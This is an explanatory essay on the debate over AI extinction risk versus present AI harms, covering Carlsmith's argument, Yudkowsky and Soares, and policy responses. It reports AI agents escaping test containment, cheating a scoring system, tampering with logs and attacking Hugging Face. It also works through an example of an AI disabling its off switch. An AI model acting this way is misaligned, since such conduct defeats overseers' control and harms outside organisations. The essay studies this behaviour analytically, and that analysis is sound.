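# Does rapid AI progress put human lives at risk, and should future harms outweigh present ones?

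## The two kinds of harm and how the dispute over them began

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that once needed a human mind, such as driving a car, screening job applicants, writing software or holding a conversation. The most capable are general-purpose systems, which learn from vast amounts of text and other data and can attempt almost any task a user types in. Their abilities have grown very quickly, and people who study them disagree about the consequences. Some researchers, including several at the companies that build the systems, think continued progress could kill very large numbers of people, perhaps everyone, and that preventing this should take priority over the harm AI does now. Others think the evidence for this danger is thin and that the people AI is already hurting have a stronger claim to attention, money and legal protection.

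### What the words mean

Present harms are injuries, deaths and injustices that AI systems have already caused or are causing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites the AI Incident Database, a public record of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Typical entries include crashes of self-driving cars, hiring or lending software that treated some applicants unfairly, and leaks of private data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, adds scams, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent. It also acknowledges that there are few good figures on how common or severe these abuses are.

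A catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Researchers set different thresholds, often 10%, which today would mean about 820 million deaths. Grey and Segerie also use roughly 10%, but they count people affected rather than people killed, so mass unemployment across several continents could qualify. One of their historical examples, the influenza pandemic of 1918, killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of the world's population at the time, so it would not meet a 10% threshold for deaths.

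Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed half of humanity would be a catastrophe, but not necessarily an existential one, because the survivors might rebuild. The second part of the definition covers outcomes that need not kill many people, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, would limit the term to extinction, on the grounds that the public debate is mostly about extinction.

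Capabilities are what an AI system is able to do, as distinct from what it is inclined or permitted to do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds them in nearly all. An article in The Conversation defines "super AI" more strictly, as AI that is better than people at every task. People can expect superintelligence and still doubt that it will cause human extinction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is among the best-known critics of the extinction scenario, but he presumes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that superintelligent machines will come eventually.

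An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend or would not want. Bengio and colleagues describe a small experiment that shows how this can happen. Researchers trained a game-playing program to collect a coin that was always in the same spot during training. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still play the game well but had learned the wrong goal, which is harmless in a game. The worry about far more capable systems also draws on a claim called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as power and self-preservation.

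AI could cause a catastrophe without being misaligned. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes to extinction in the literature. In the first, an AI system escapes control and pursues its own goals, a scenario that usually assumes AGI or superintelligence. The second is accident and misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a lethal pathogen, and it assumes much less about the AI.

Writers on both sides blur these terms. Swoboda and colleagues found that the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, criticising the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without signalling the shifts. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Among those sounding the alarm, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, treated "catastrophic risk",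 "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. The distinctions matter because we can learn little about the probability of one of these outcomes from someone's estimate for another.

The meaning of "AI safety" is itself unsettled. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that the term ought to cover any work that prevents or reduces harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, and that many researchers would agree if asked. In practice, those researchers often reserve the term for work on catastrophes from future systems. This narrower usage influences whose research gets funded and which experts governments invite to advise on "safety".

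### Near or distant, documented or speculative

Two distinctions recur throughout the argument, and people often confuse them. One is whether a harm is near or far off, and the other is whether it has been documented or rests on conjecture.

Critics of extinction talk tend to treat how soon a harm would come and how well evidenced it is as one question. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a notice about a paper by academic ethicists, refers to "distant-future disasters". Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, described the risks that deserve attention as "real and here now, not in a science fiction future". Each phrase makes a claim about both timing and evidence, but a harm's timing doesn't determine how strong the evidence for it is. Sea-level rise over the coming centuries is distant but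 well evidenced, while the death of everyone on Earth by 2030 would be very near, though the case for expecting it is speculative.

Some AI researchers hold the view in the second example. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work (research on preventing misalignment), put his own probability above 10% within the next decade. Such an estimate is informally called a person's p(doom). If these two are right, most of the victims would be people alive now. Showing that they are wrong requires finding a fault in their evidence or reasoning, which calling the disaster "distant" does not do.

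Evidence also varies in strength. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 recent studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape its developers' control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and copying itself to new computers. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold in real use. They then placed the evidence on a scale from "highly implausible" through "speculative" to "highly plausible".

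They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. The evidence for self-copying was only speculative, because the only two studies had conflicting results. The evidence on situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, weighed slightly against it. No study did well on the question of real use.

Uuk and colleagues say they graded the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They attribute most of the weakness in the evidence to artificial test conditions rather than to tests that found nothing. Three of the six authors work with the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on extreme AI risks, so their affiliations would lead us to expect a stronger verdict. The assessment covers only older systems, those available by mid-2025.

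Since then, it has become harder to separate present events from fears about the future. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed, within about a week of one another, that models under test had escaped the environments meant to contain them and got into real computer systems without permission. The break-outs are documented, but it is still unclear whether they are early steps towards something lethal or a more ordinary security problem.

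### One sum

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The standard way to combine them is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people alive, and a 99% chance that it kills nobody. Then the expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 8,200,000,000 = 82,000,000.

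The figure of 82 million deaths is an average, not a prediction, because in the example either everyone dies or no one does. Across a hundred worlds facing the same odds, we would expect one to lose its whole population, an average of 82 million deaths per world. By this measure, a harm certain to kill 100,000 people a year would take 820 years to reach the same total.

That explains why the argument appeals to people who think in these terms and makes others uneasy. The result depends entirely on the assumed probability. With a chance of one in 10,000, the expected deaths fall to 820,000, and with one in a million they fall to 8,200. No one can work out the right probability from past cases, because there are none. A death count also leaves out much of what the incident records contain, such as the injustice of an unfairly refused loan. Nor does the size of a danger show how many lives a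 particular law or research grant would save.

Hardly anyone disputes the multiplication. The dispute is about whether such a sum should be trusted and acted on.

### From the 2023 statement to September 2026

People had warned about AI long before 2023, but the warnings became a public dispute that spring. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter published their objection in the middle of that month, before the best-known text of the dispute appeared.

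The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. It states in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. David Krueger, the researcher who proposed the format, wanted a text short enough for a broad group to accept. As a result, it gave no probability, date or remedy, and it did not mention present harm. But Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once.

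The first replies came within a day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It added that if the signatories really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe us out, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

In June the journal *Nature* joined the dispute with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) replied in July, in *Nature and the Machines*, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Neither was neutral on the question, since Price had helped to run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and Connelly was then its director.

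Governments first moved towards concern about human extinction and then away from it. International summits in 2023 and 2024 concentrated on safety. Brookings, an American think tank, noted that policymakers at the Paris summit in February 2025 turned from existential risk to other matters. It approved of the shift for the time being but urged officials to understand the long-term threat.

The dispute flared up again on 8 September 2026, when Coxon announced his resignation on X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Fortune reported, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger had publicly agreed with his departing colleague and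 added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan.

Within days, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Musk, were calling for a slowdown. On 14 September, two left-wing American magazines took opposite sides. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) wrote that talk of extinction gives executives a convenient way to avoid known harms. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

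### The main positions

- Coxon, Hubinger and others who share their fear hold that fast-growing capabilities could kill everyone, possibly within years, and that preventing this should come first.
- Mittelstadt and Wachter, and Lennard after them, hold that AI is already doing harm to identifiable people, and that those harms should get the attention.
- Marcus holds that nobody has given a convincing account of how a hostile superintelligence would get from its motive to the death of every human being, and that AI poses other dangers which are real.
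- Sceptics about the arithmetic hold that a guessed probability, even a carefully guessed one, cannot carry the weight that an expected-value sum puts on it.
- Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, hold that taking the extreme danger seriously is no reason to stop talking about present harms, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini would judge every effort to reduce AI harm on its merits.
- Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, holds that extinction claims are overblown and serve "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them; Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) sets out her view.

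One person can hold several of these views at once. Marcus rejects the extinction scenario on its merits and also thinks that a decade of talking about it has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

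## The case that faster AI progress endangers everyone

Most people who expect AI to kill enormous numbers of people rely on a version of the same argument. AI systems will become extremely capable, some will pursue goals that nobody intended, power will help them reach those goals, and people won't be able to take that power back. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split this argument into six premises and gave each a probability, so that readers who reject the conclusion can see where they disagree. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk among other causes.

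### Six premises and their product

The premises cover the years up to 2070, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some skill that brings power (science, hacking and military strategy are examples), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He gave this 65%, mostly from his own forecast of AI progress.
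2. People will have strong incentives to build APS systems. He gave this 80%. His doubt was that a collection of narrower tools, none of which plans anything, might do most of the useful work.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to put into use. He gave this 40%. Training selects for behaviour that developers can measure and gives them no direct control over the objectives behind it, which worried him. But he expected ordinary testing to expose many faults, and a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets.
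4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. He gave this 65%. Smaller accidents would probably come first and provoke a response, and companies have good reasons to avoid a disaster of that size.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. He gave this 40%. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thought the world might well get its act together after a shock like that.
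6. Such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He gave this 95%, and admitted that he hadn't thought about it very much.

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%.

The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, but we can calculate how much AI progress alone would raise the total. Someone who became certain that APS systems were coming, and kept the other five figures, would get about 8%. Adding certainty about the incentives to build them raises this to just under 10%. Going much higher requires higher probabilities for the later steps, in which misaligned systems get into use and nobody manages to stop them. An impressive new model is mainly evidence that APS systems are possible, and is weaker evidence for the other premises.

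Carlsmith's 5% is the chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future, not the chance that everyone dies. He mentions biological weapons and attacks on food, water and air as ways this might happen, but also says that AI systems could gain most of their power peacefully, by selling valuable goods and services. The chance of mass death is therefore some fraction of his figure, which he doesn't specify. But the 5% leaves out misuse by people, and he regards it as a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

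He asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. With optimistic and pessimistic inputs, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He added that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it, and that he suspected detailed visions of the future like this one generally turn out wrong.

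Some critics think Carlsmith's method makes the danger look too small. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that it would be better to ask what has to go right for us to be safe than to list six steps to disaster. As an illustration, if safety requires five independent things to go right and each has an 80% chance, all five go right only about 33% of the time. Nate Soares raised a similar objection. Carlsmith had anticipated part of this and tried a version with three premises, which also came to about 5%, though he conceded that he was used to his own numbers by then. Which list is better depends on what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent disaster, and that is a large part of what people disagree about.

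### Why very different goals would make power useful

Carlsmith's argument needs a link between a badly chosen goal and a threat to people. Instrumental convergence supplies it.

Suppose an AI system's only objective is to finish a month-long project, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the off switch alone, it has a 90% chance of finishing. If it disables the switch, there is a probability d that the operators notice and shut it down at once, so its chance of finishing is 1 − d. Disabling the switch is therefore the better plan whenever d is below 10%, whether the project is a cancer drug or an advertising campaign. Similar reasoning applies to gaining money, computing power and influence over people, since more of any of them would help with most projects.

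The example involves a system that plans, understands its situation well enough to see that power would help, and has an objective that extends some way into the future, but it involves no hatred of humans or instinct for survival. A chess program meets none of those three conditions, however well it plays. An objective that heavily penalized interference would also change the system's calculation, and much of alignment research aims to give systems such objectives.

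Good behaviour can mislead for the same reason. With d at 30%, cooperation is the better plan and the system looks safe. If the system gets better at hiding its actions and d falls to 5%, interference becomes the better plan, even though the objective hasn't changed. Carlsmith therefore thinks a misaligned system might behave well long after its release. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't act to prevent the clean-up.

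An AI with an incentive to seek power would still be a long way from getting it. The means he considers include hacking, renting or stealing computing power, making money, paying or deceiving people, and taking over automated factories and weapons. Each has obstacles, since defenders will have AI too, laboratories and factories are hard to hide, and a system that beats the best individual worker may still lose to a well-equipped organisation. Gary Marcus criticises this part of the argument, complaining that nobody has traced a convincing path from motive to everyone's death.

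The danger also does not require one dominant machine. Carlsmith points out that no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees have very little say in what happens to them. He finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive, because chimpanzees did not steer human evolution, whereas we can control much about how we build AI.

### AI that helps build better AI

Many versions of the argument add that AI could speed up its own development. In what researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI does part of the work of building the next generation, which then does more of the work of building the one after that. If the first generation took 12 months and each one after it took half as long as the one before, ten generations would take slightly less than 24 months. People who had planned on ten years of gradual improvement would have only two, and most of the change would come in the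 last few weeks.

Self-improvement might not compound in this way, because better models also need chips, experiments and sometimes slow feedback from the physical world. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it would. But AI has begun to contribute to its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors.

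He also treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies have for years used AI to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. The extreme case would be a model that builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do that yet but may be able to soon, and that any company that allowed it would be acting dangerously.

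Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap of this kind. He paid less attention to such leaps than earlier writers had, and he also worried about gradual progress.

### The claim that everyone will die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a far stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they write that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence using methods and knowledge like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, and Soares is its president.

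Their main reason is that developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece. Engineers set up a structure containing billions of numbers, and an automatic process adjusts those numbers until the outputs score well. Engineers don't write the system's goals by hand, and nobody can reliably read them off afterwards. The program that learned to run to the coin's usual place instead of to the coin is a small example of how training for one goal can produce another. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with what *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, prometheusroot's web page about their book, calls "weird, strange, alien preferences". Such a system would not need to hate us to endanger us, because we would be in its way or using something it could use.

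Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a conditional claim and does not predict when somebody will build the machine. In Carlsmith's terms, they treat it as nearly certain that the machine, once built, will be misaligned, seek power and succeed, and that the outcome will be fatal. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes loss of control as the default outcome in their account.

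Carlsmith's probabilities for his last four premises multiply to about 10%. Four premises at 95% each would give 81%, and four at 99% would give 96%. So people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence can't seriously doubt any of the four. If they gave developers even a 30% chance of finding a working alignment method in time, the probability of disaster could be no higher than 70%.

Some of the gap comes from the definitions. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at certain important tasks, while a superintelligence would greatly exceed them at nearly all tasks. Someone could agree with much of both works if they think an APS system would probably remain under control but a superintelligence probably wouldn't.

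According to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, many people in the industry accept that superintelligent AI will arrive and be powerful, but disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether anyone can give it beneficial goals. The article instead argues that Yudkowsky and Soares badly underestimate how easy it will be for humans to stay in control of even a very intelligent system.

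Like many of its critics, I think the point about growing AI is a good reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't show that no method could work. We can't fully inspect the objectives of today's models, but researchers can test them, study their internal workings and change how they train them. Anyone who claims that disaster is nearly certain has to rule out all those methods succeeding before anyone builds a superintelligence. The book's strongest argument is that failure with a superintelligence might allow no second attempt. That is a reason to demand a great deal of evidence before going ahead, even for someone who puts the chance of disaster far below 95%.

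### Mass death without a runaway AI

AI could also help people kill on purpose. The usual example is an engineered pathogen. An infection spreads by copying itself, so the attackers' budget doesn't limit the number of victims as it would with bombs. This means even a small group could in principle start a pandemic.

Few people have the skills to make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and that has helped protect us. Suppose that 10,000 people could make one, and that one person in a million would want to. If ability and desire are unrelated, we would expect 0.01 people to have both. If AI tutoring raised the number of capable people to 10 million, we would expect ten. These figures are invented, and they ignore the need for materials, the difficulty of laboratory work and the police, any of which might stop most attempts. But they show why some researchers worry about expert help becoming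 widely available, even if each user is very unlikely to be malicious.

This route avoids the most disputed parts of Carlsmith's argument, because an AI could help the wrong person cause a catastrophe without having goals of its own or being superintelligent. However, killing a tenth of humanity with a pathogen would be much easier than killing everyone, because some people live in isolation and others would survive infection. Misuse therefore strengthens the case that AI could cause a catastrophe more than the case that it could cause extinction.

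Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether a model can help build a biological weapon depends on the protections its developers install and how they test them, and that AI is likely to be among the best tools for defence. But one company's precautions only cover its own models. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one company refuses to let its model help with pathogens, another developer's model will probably have the same ability within about a year, with whatever safeguards that developer chooses.

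### Why the speed itself is said to be dangerous

The argument for slowing AI down is that people would have more time to learn how to reduce these dangers. Delay alone wouldn't remove them, because a system that would be lethal in 2028 would be just as lethal in 2035 if nobody had learned anything in between.

Safety researchers currently have to study models that keep changing. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when the idea came up in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like investigating human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models do show the relevant faults, and he believes that studying them for an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a month of delay would improve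 safety more now than it would have three years ago, provided that researchers use it.

Competition makes it hard to take that month. Carlsmith uses the term "alignment tax" for the money or performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. A company that uses the safer method falls behind one that doesn't, so the least careful developer sets the pace unless a law or agreement holds everyone to the same standard. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes Anthropic's statement that if one laboratory paused alone, "It would change who the front-runner is". That's a decent argument for coordination, but every company in the race can also use it to excuse itself.

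Amodei admits that being in front speeds up the whole field, but he thinks a "race to the top" outweighs this effect. He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic for a responsible practice, they tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is Anthropic's own experience with recruits. Only an outsider with data from several companies could show that the benefit is larger than the acceleration.

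Rapid progress also makes it harder for societies to make technology safe in the usual way, by having accidents and then fixing the cause. Carlsmith gives product recalls, new laws and international agreements as examples of possible responses, and notes that high-profile nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. He thinks similar responses could well avert an AI catastrophe. But they take time, and rapid progress leaves less of it between one failure and the next, more capable system. If a failure leaves people unable to intervene, they can't correct it at all. Faster progress also makes a lead of a few months a bigger advantage.

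Governments are slower still, and a legislature can easily spend four years on one bill. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Four years earlier, he wrote, AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and now they write most of the code that the big AI companies use.

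Delay also does harm. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and if he is right, delaying it will mean that some people die who would have been cured. Whether a delay is worth those deaths depends on how much safer it makes us, which is hard to judge without knowing how badly current systems can behave.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best recent evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools, with little supervision). According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data.

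OpenAI allowed outsiders to investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that the agents had coordinated an attack lasting several days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. In his own summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a general method of cheating on the test within four hours, then spent days looking for ways to make the scoring system accept their cheats. Some agents tried to tamper with the logs.

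Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week after it happened. It also notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators did have more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

This episode supports instrumental convergence. The agents were pursuing a better test score, a harmless goal in itself, and in pursuing it they broke into another organisation's computers and interfered with the people checking their work. The episode also partly answers the complaint of Uuk and colleagues that the evidence on loss of control came from artificial tests, because it began in a test but led to a real attack on an outside company, Hugging Face.

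The incident is much weaker evidence of lethal risk. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents were trying to harm people or gain lasting control. OpenAI had set them a hacking test, so the attempt to hack was unsurprising. The failure was in what they attacked and whom they tried to fool. An AI system in a hospital or a bank might not have behaved this way.

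Amodei fears a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities. He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, one might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Some people might die if hospitals or power supplies failed. The damage would still fall short of the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that even harm on that scale would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. To kill a large share of humanity, a swarm would need further abilities, such as making weapons or pathogens, and the agents at Hugging Face showed no sign of those.

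One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and possibly the last we will get. Carlsmith had predicted such incidents and saw them as a reason for hope because they would provoke a response. There has been some response, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Stronger containment may hold the next swarm for longer, but it won't change the agents' goals.

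### A resignation, an essay and a six-week delay

The public was still very anxious about the break-in when Coxon resigned on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. He wrote in a seven-post thread that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that neither was acting responsibly. The thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog.

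Several colleagues backed Coxon. *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) reported warnings from both current and former employees. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Hubinger reposted the thread, confirmed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. paddo gives Hubinger's period as "this decade", or by about 2030, which would be a considerably more alarming forecast. Coxon's own deadline was the end of the decade, so the two periods may have been confused in the retelling.

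Forlini, a technology reporter, objected that the thread was vague. Coxon named no dangerous project that someone could shut down, released no documents, and proposed no law. Her criticism is fair, and the vagueness limits what we can learn from the episode. Coxon and Hubinger have shown that some people building AI sincerely believe there is a serious chance of disaster. These people know the technology well and may have seen models that the public hasn't. But neither Coxon nor Hubinger pointed to a finding that outsiders could check, and people who choose to work on alignment were probably more worried than average before they started. We can learn from Hubinger's figure what a well-informed person believes, but not why he believes it.

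According to paddo, Amodei said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He then published a plan to keep building, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access much like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, while President Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China.

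A company that believes AI could kill everyone isn't necessarily inconsistent if it keeps building it. Stepping aside might make things worse if less careful companies would take the lead. This defence works for Anthropic only if it reduces the danger by making its rivals more careful more than it adds to the danger by speeding them up. The defence would also justify building at almost any level of risk, as long as someone else was willing to continue.

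In November Amodei went a little further. StanislavKrym quotes his announcement that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called the delay "very substantial" given how close together the companies are. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

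The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much a six-week delay to Anthropic's training run postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland, writing for the group, reported a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The gain is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The group's model relies on many uncertain assumptions, and the estimate doesn't include other benefits, such as better protection of the weights from thieves if Anthropic uses the six weeks for that.

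The group has more hope for waiting periods, in which a company would have to hold back a new model before using it to develop better ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about 2 weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about 4 weeks. Amodei has suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In the group's model, this would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

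Lifland and his colleagues doubt that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, and they think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so they would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei believes that, with the right choices, companies can make the risks very small while they keep building AI.

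## The case for putting present harms first

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long the world should wait before building more powerful AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna think this is the wrong debate. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna is director of research, and Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) recounts that Google fired Gebru in 2020 over a paper on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The paper warned of their financial and environmental costs and their tendency to promote racism.

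Bender and Hanna made this case in early 2024 in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation and fake pornography as dangers of tools already on sale, and described the end of humanity as an imagined danger. They have kept to this view since. When Senator Sanders hosted a panel on AI's existential threat, Bender and Hanna (2026) called it the latest stop on his "descent into doomerism" in an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*.

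The case for putting present harms first combines several arguments about what victims are owed, which harms we know how to reduce, who is to blame, and what companies gain from fear. A reader can accept some of these arguments without the others.

### What injured people are owed

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because face-recognition software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a shoplifter on a security video. They held him for about 30 hours. Williams had a claim against particular people for that wrong, and a court hearing such a claim doesn't consider whether the compensation would save more lives if the city spent it on pandemic research.

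*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* is Müller and Spielkamp's position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They want AI policy to retain moral views on which a benefit elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They complain that expected-value calculations push such views aside because dignity and justice are hard to quantify. They write that AlgorithmWatch takes the long term seriously but objects when superintelligence overrides all other questions.

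I find this persuasive about what Detroit owed Williams. It is less helpful to a government deciding how to spend its next million dollars, since most public spending on safety protects people who haven't been hurt yet and can't be identified. A company that lets poison seep into a town's water wrongs the residents before anyone falls ill. If Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade were right, AI companies would likewise be exposing everyone now alive to a serious risk of death without their consent, and a defender of rights would have as much reason to object as anyone.

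### Harms with known remedies

Williams sued, and in 2024 Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a face-recognition match. The rule costs little, and a lawyer can tell whether an officer has broken it. Nobody has an equivalent rule for superintelligence, and one couldn't be tested yet because superintelligence doesn't exist. So even someone who thinks extinction would be far worse than wrongful arrests might expect an hour of work on police procedure to achieve more than an hour on preventing extinction.

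Much of AlgorithmWatch's own work is practical in this way. The organisation develops methods for assessing how a system would affect people's fundamental rights. It also examined chatbots during regional elections in Germany and a national election in Switzerland, and found that the chatbots' safeguards did not properly recognise and protect regional candidates.

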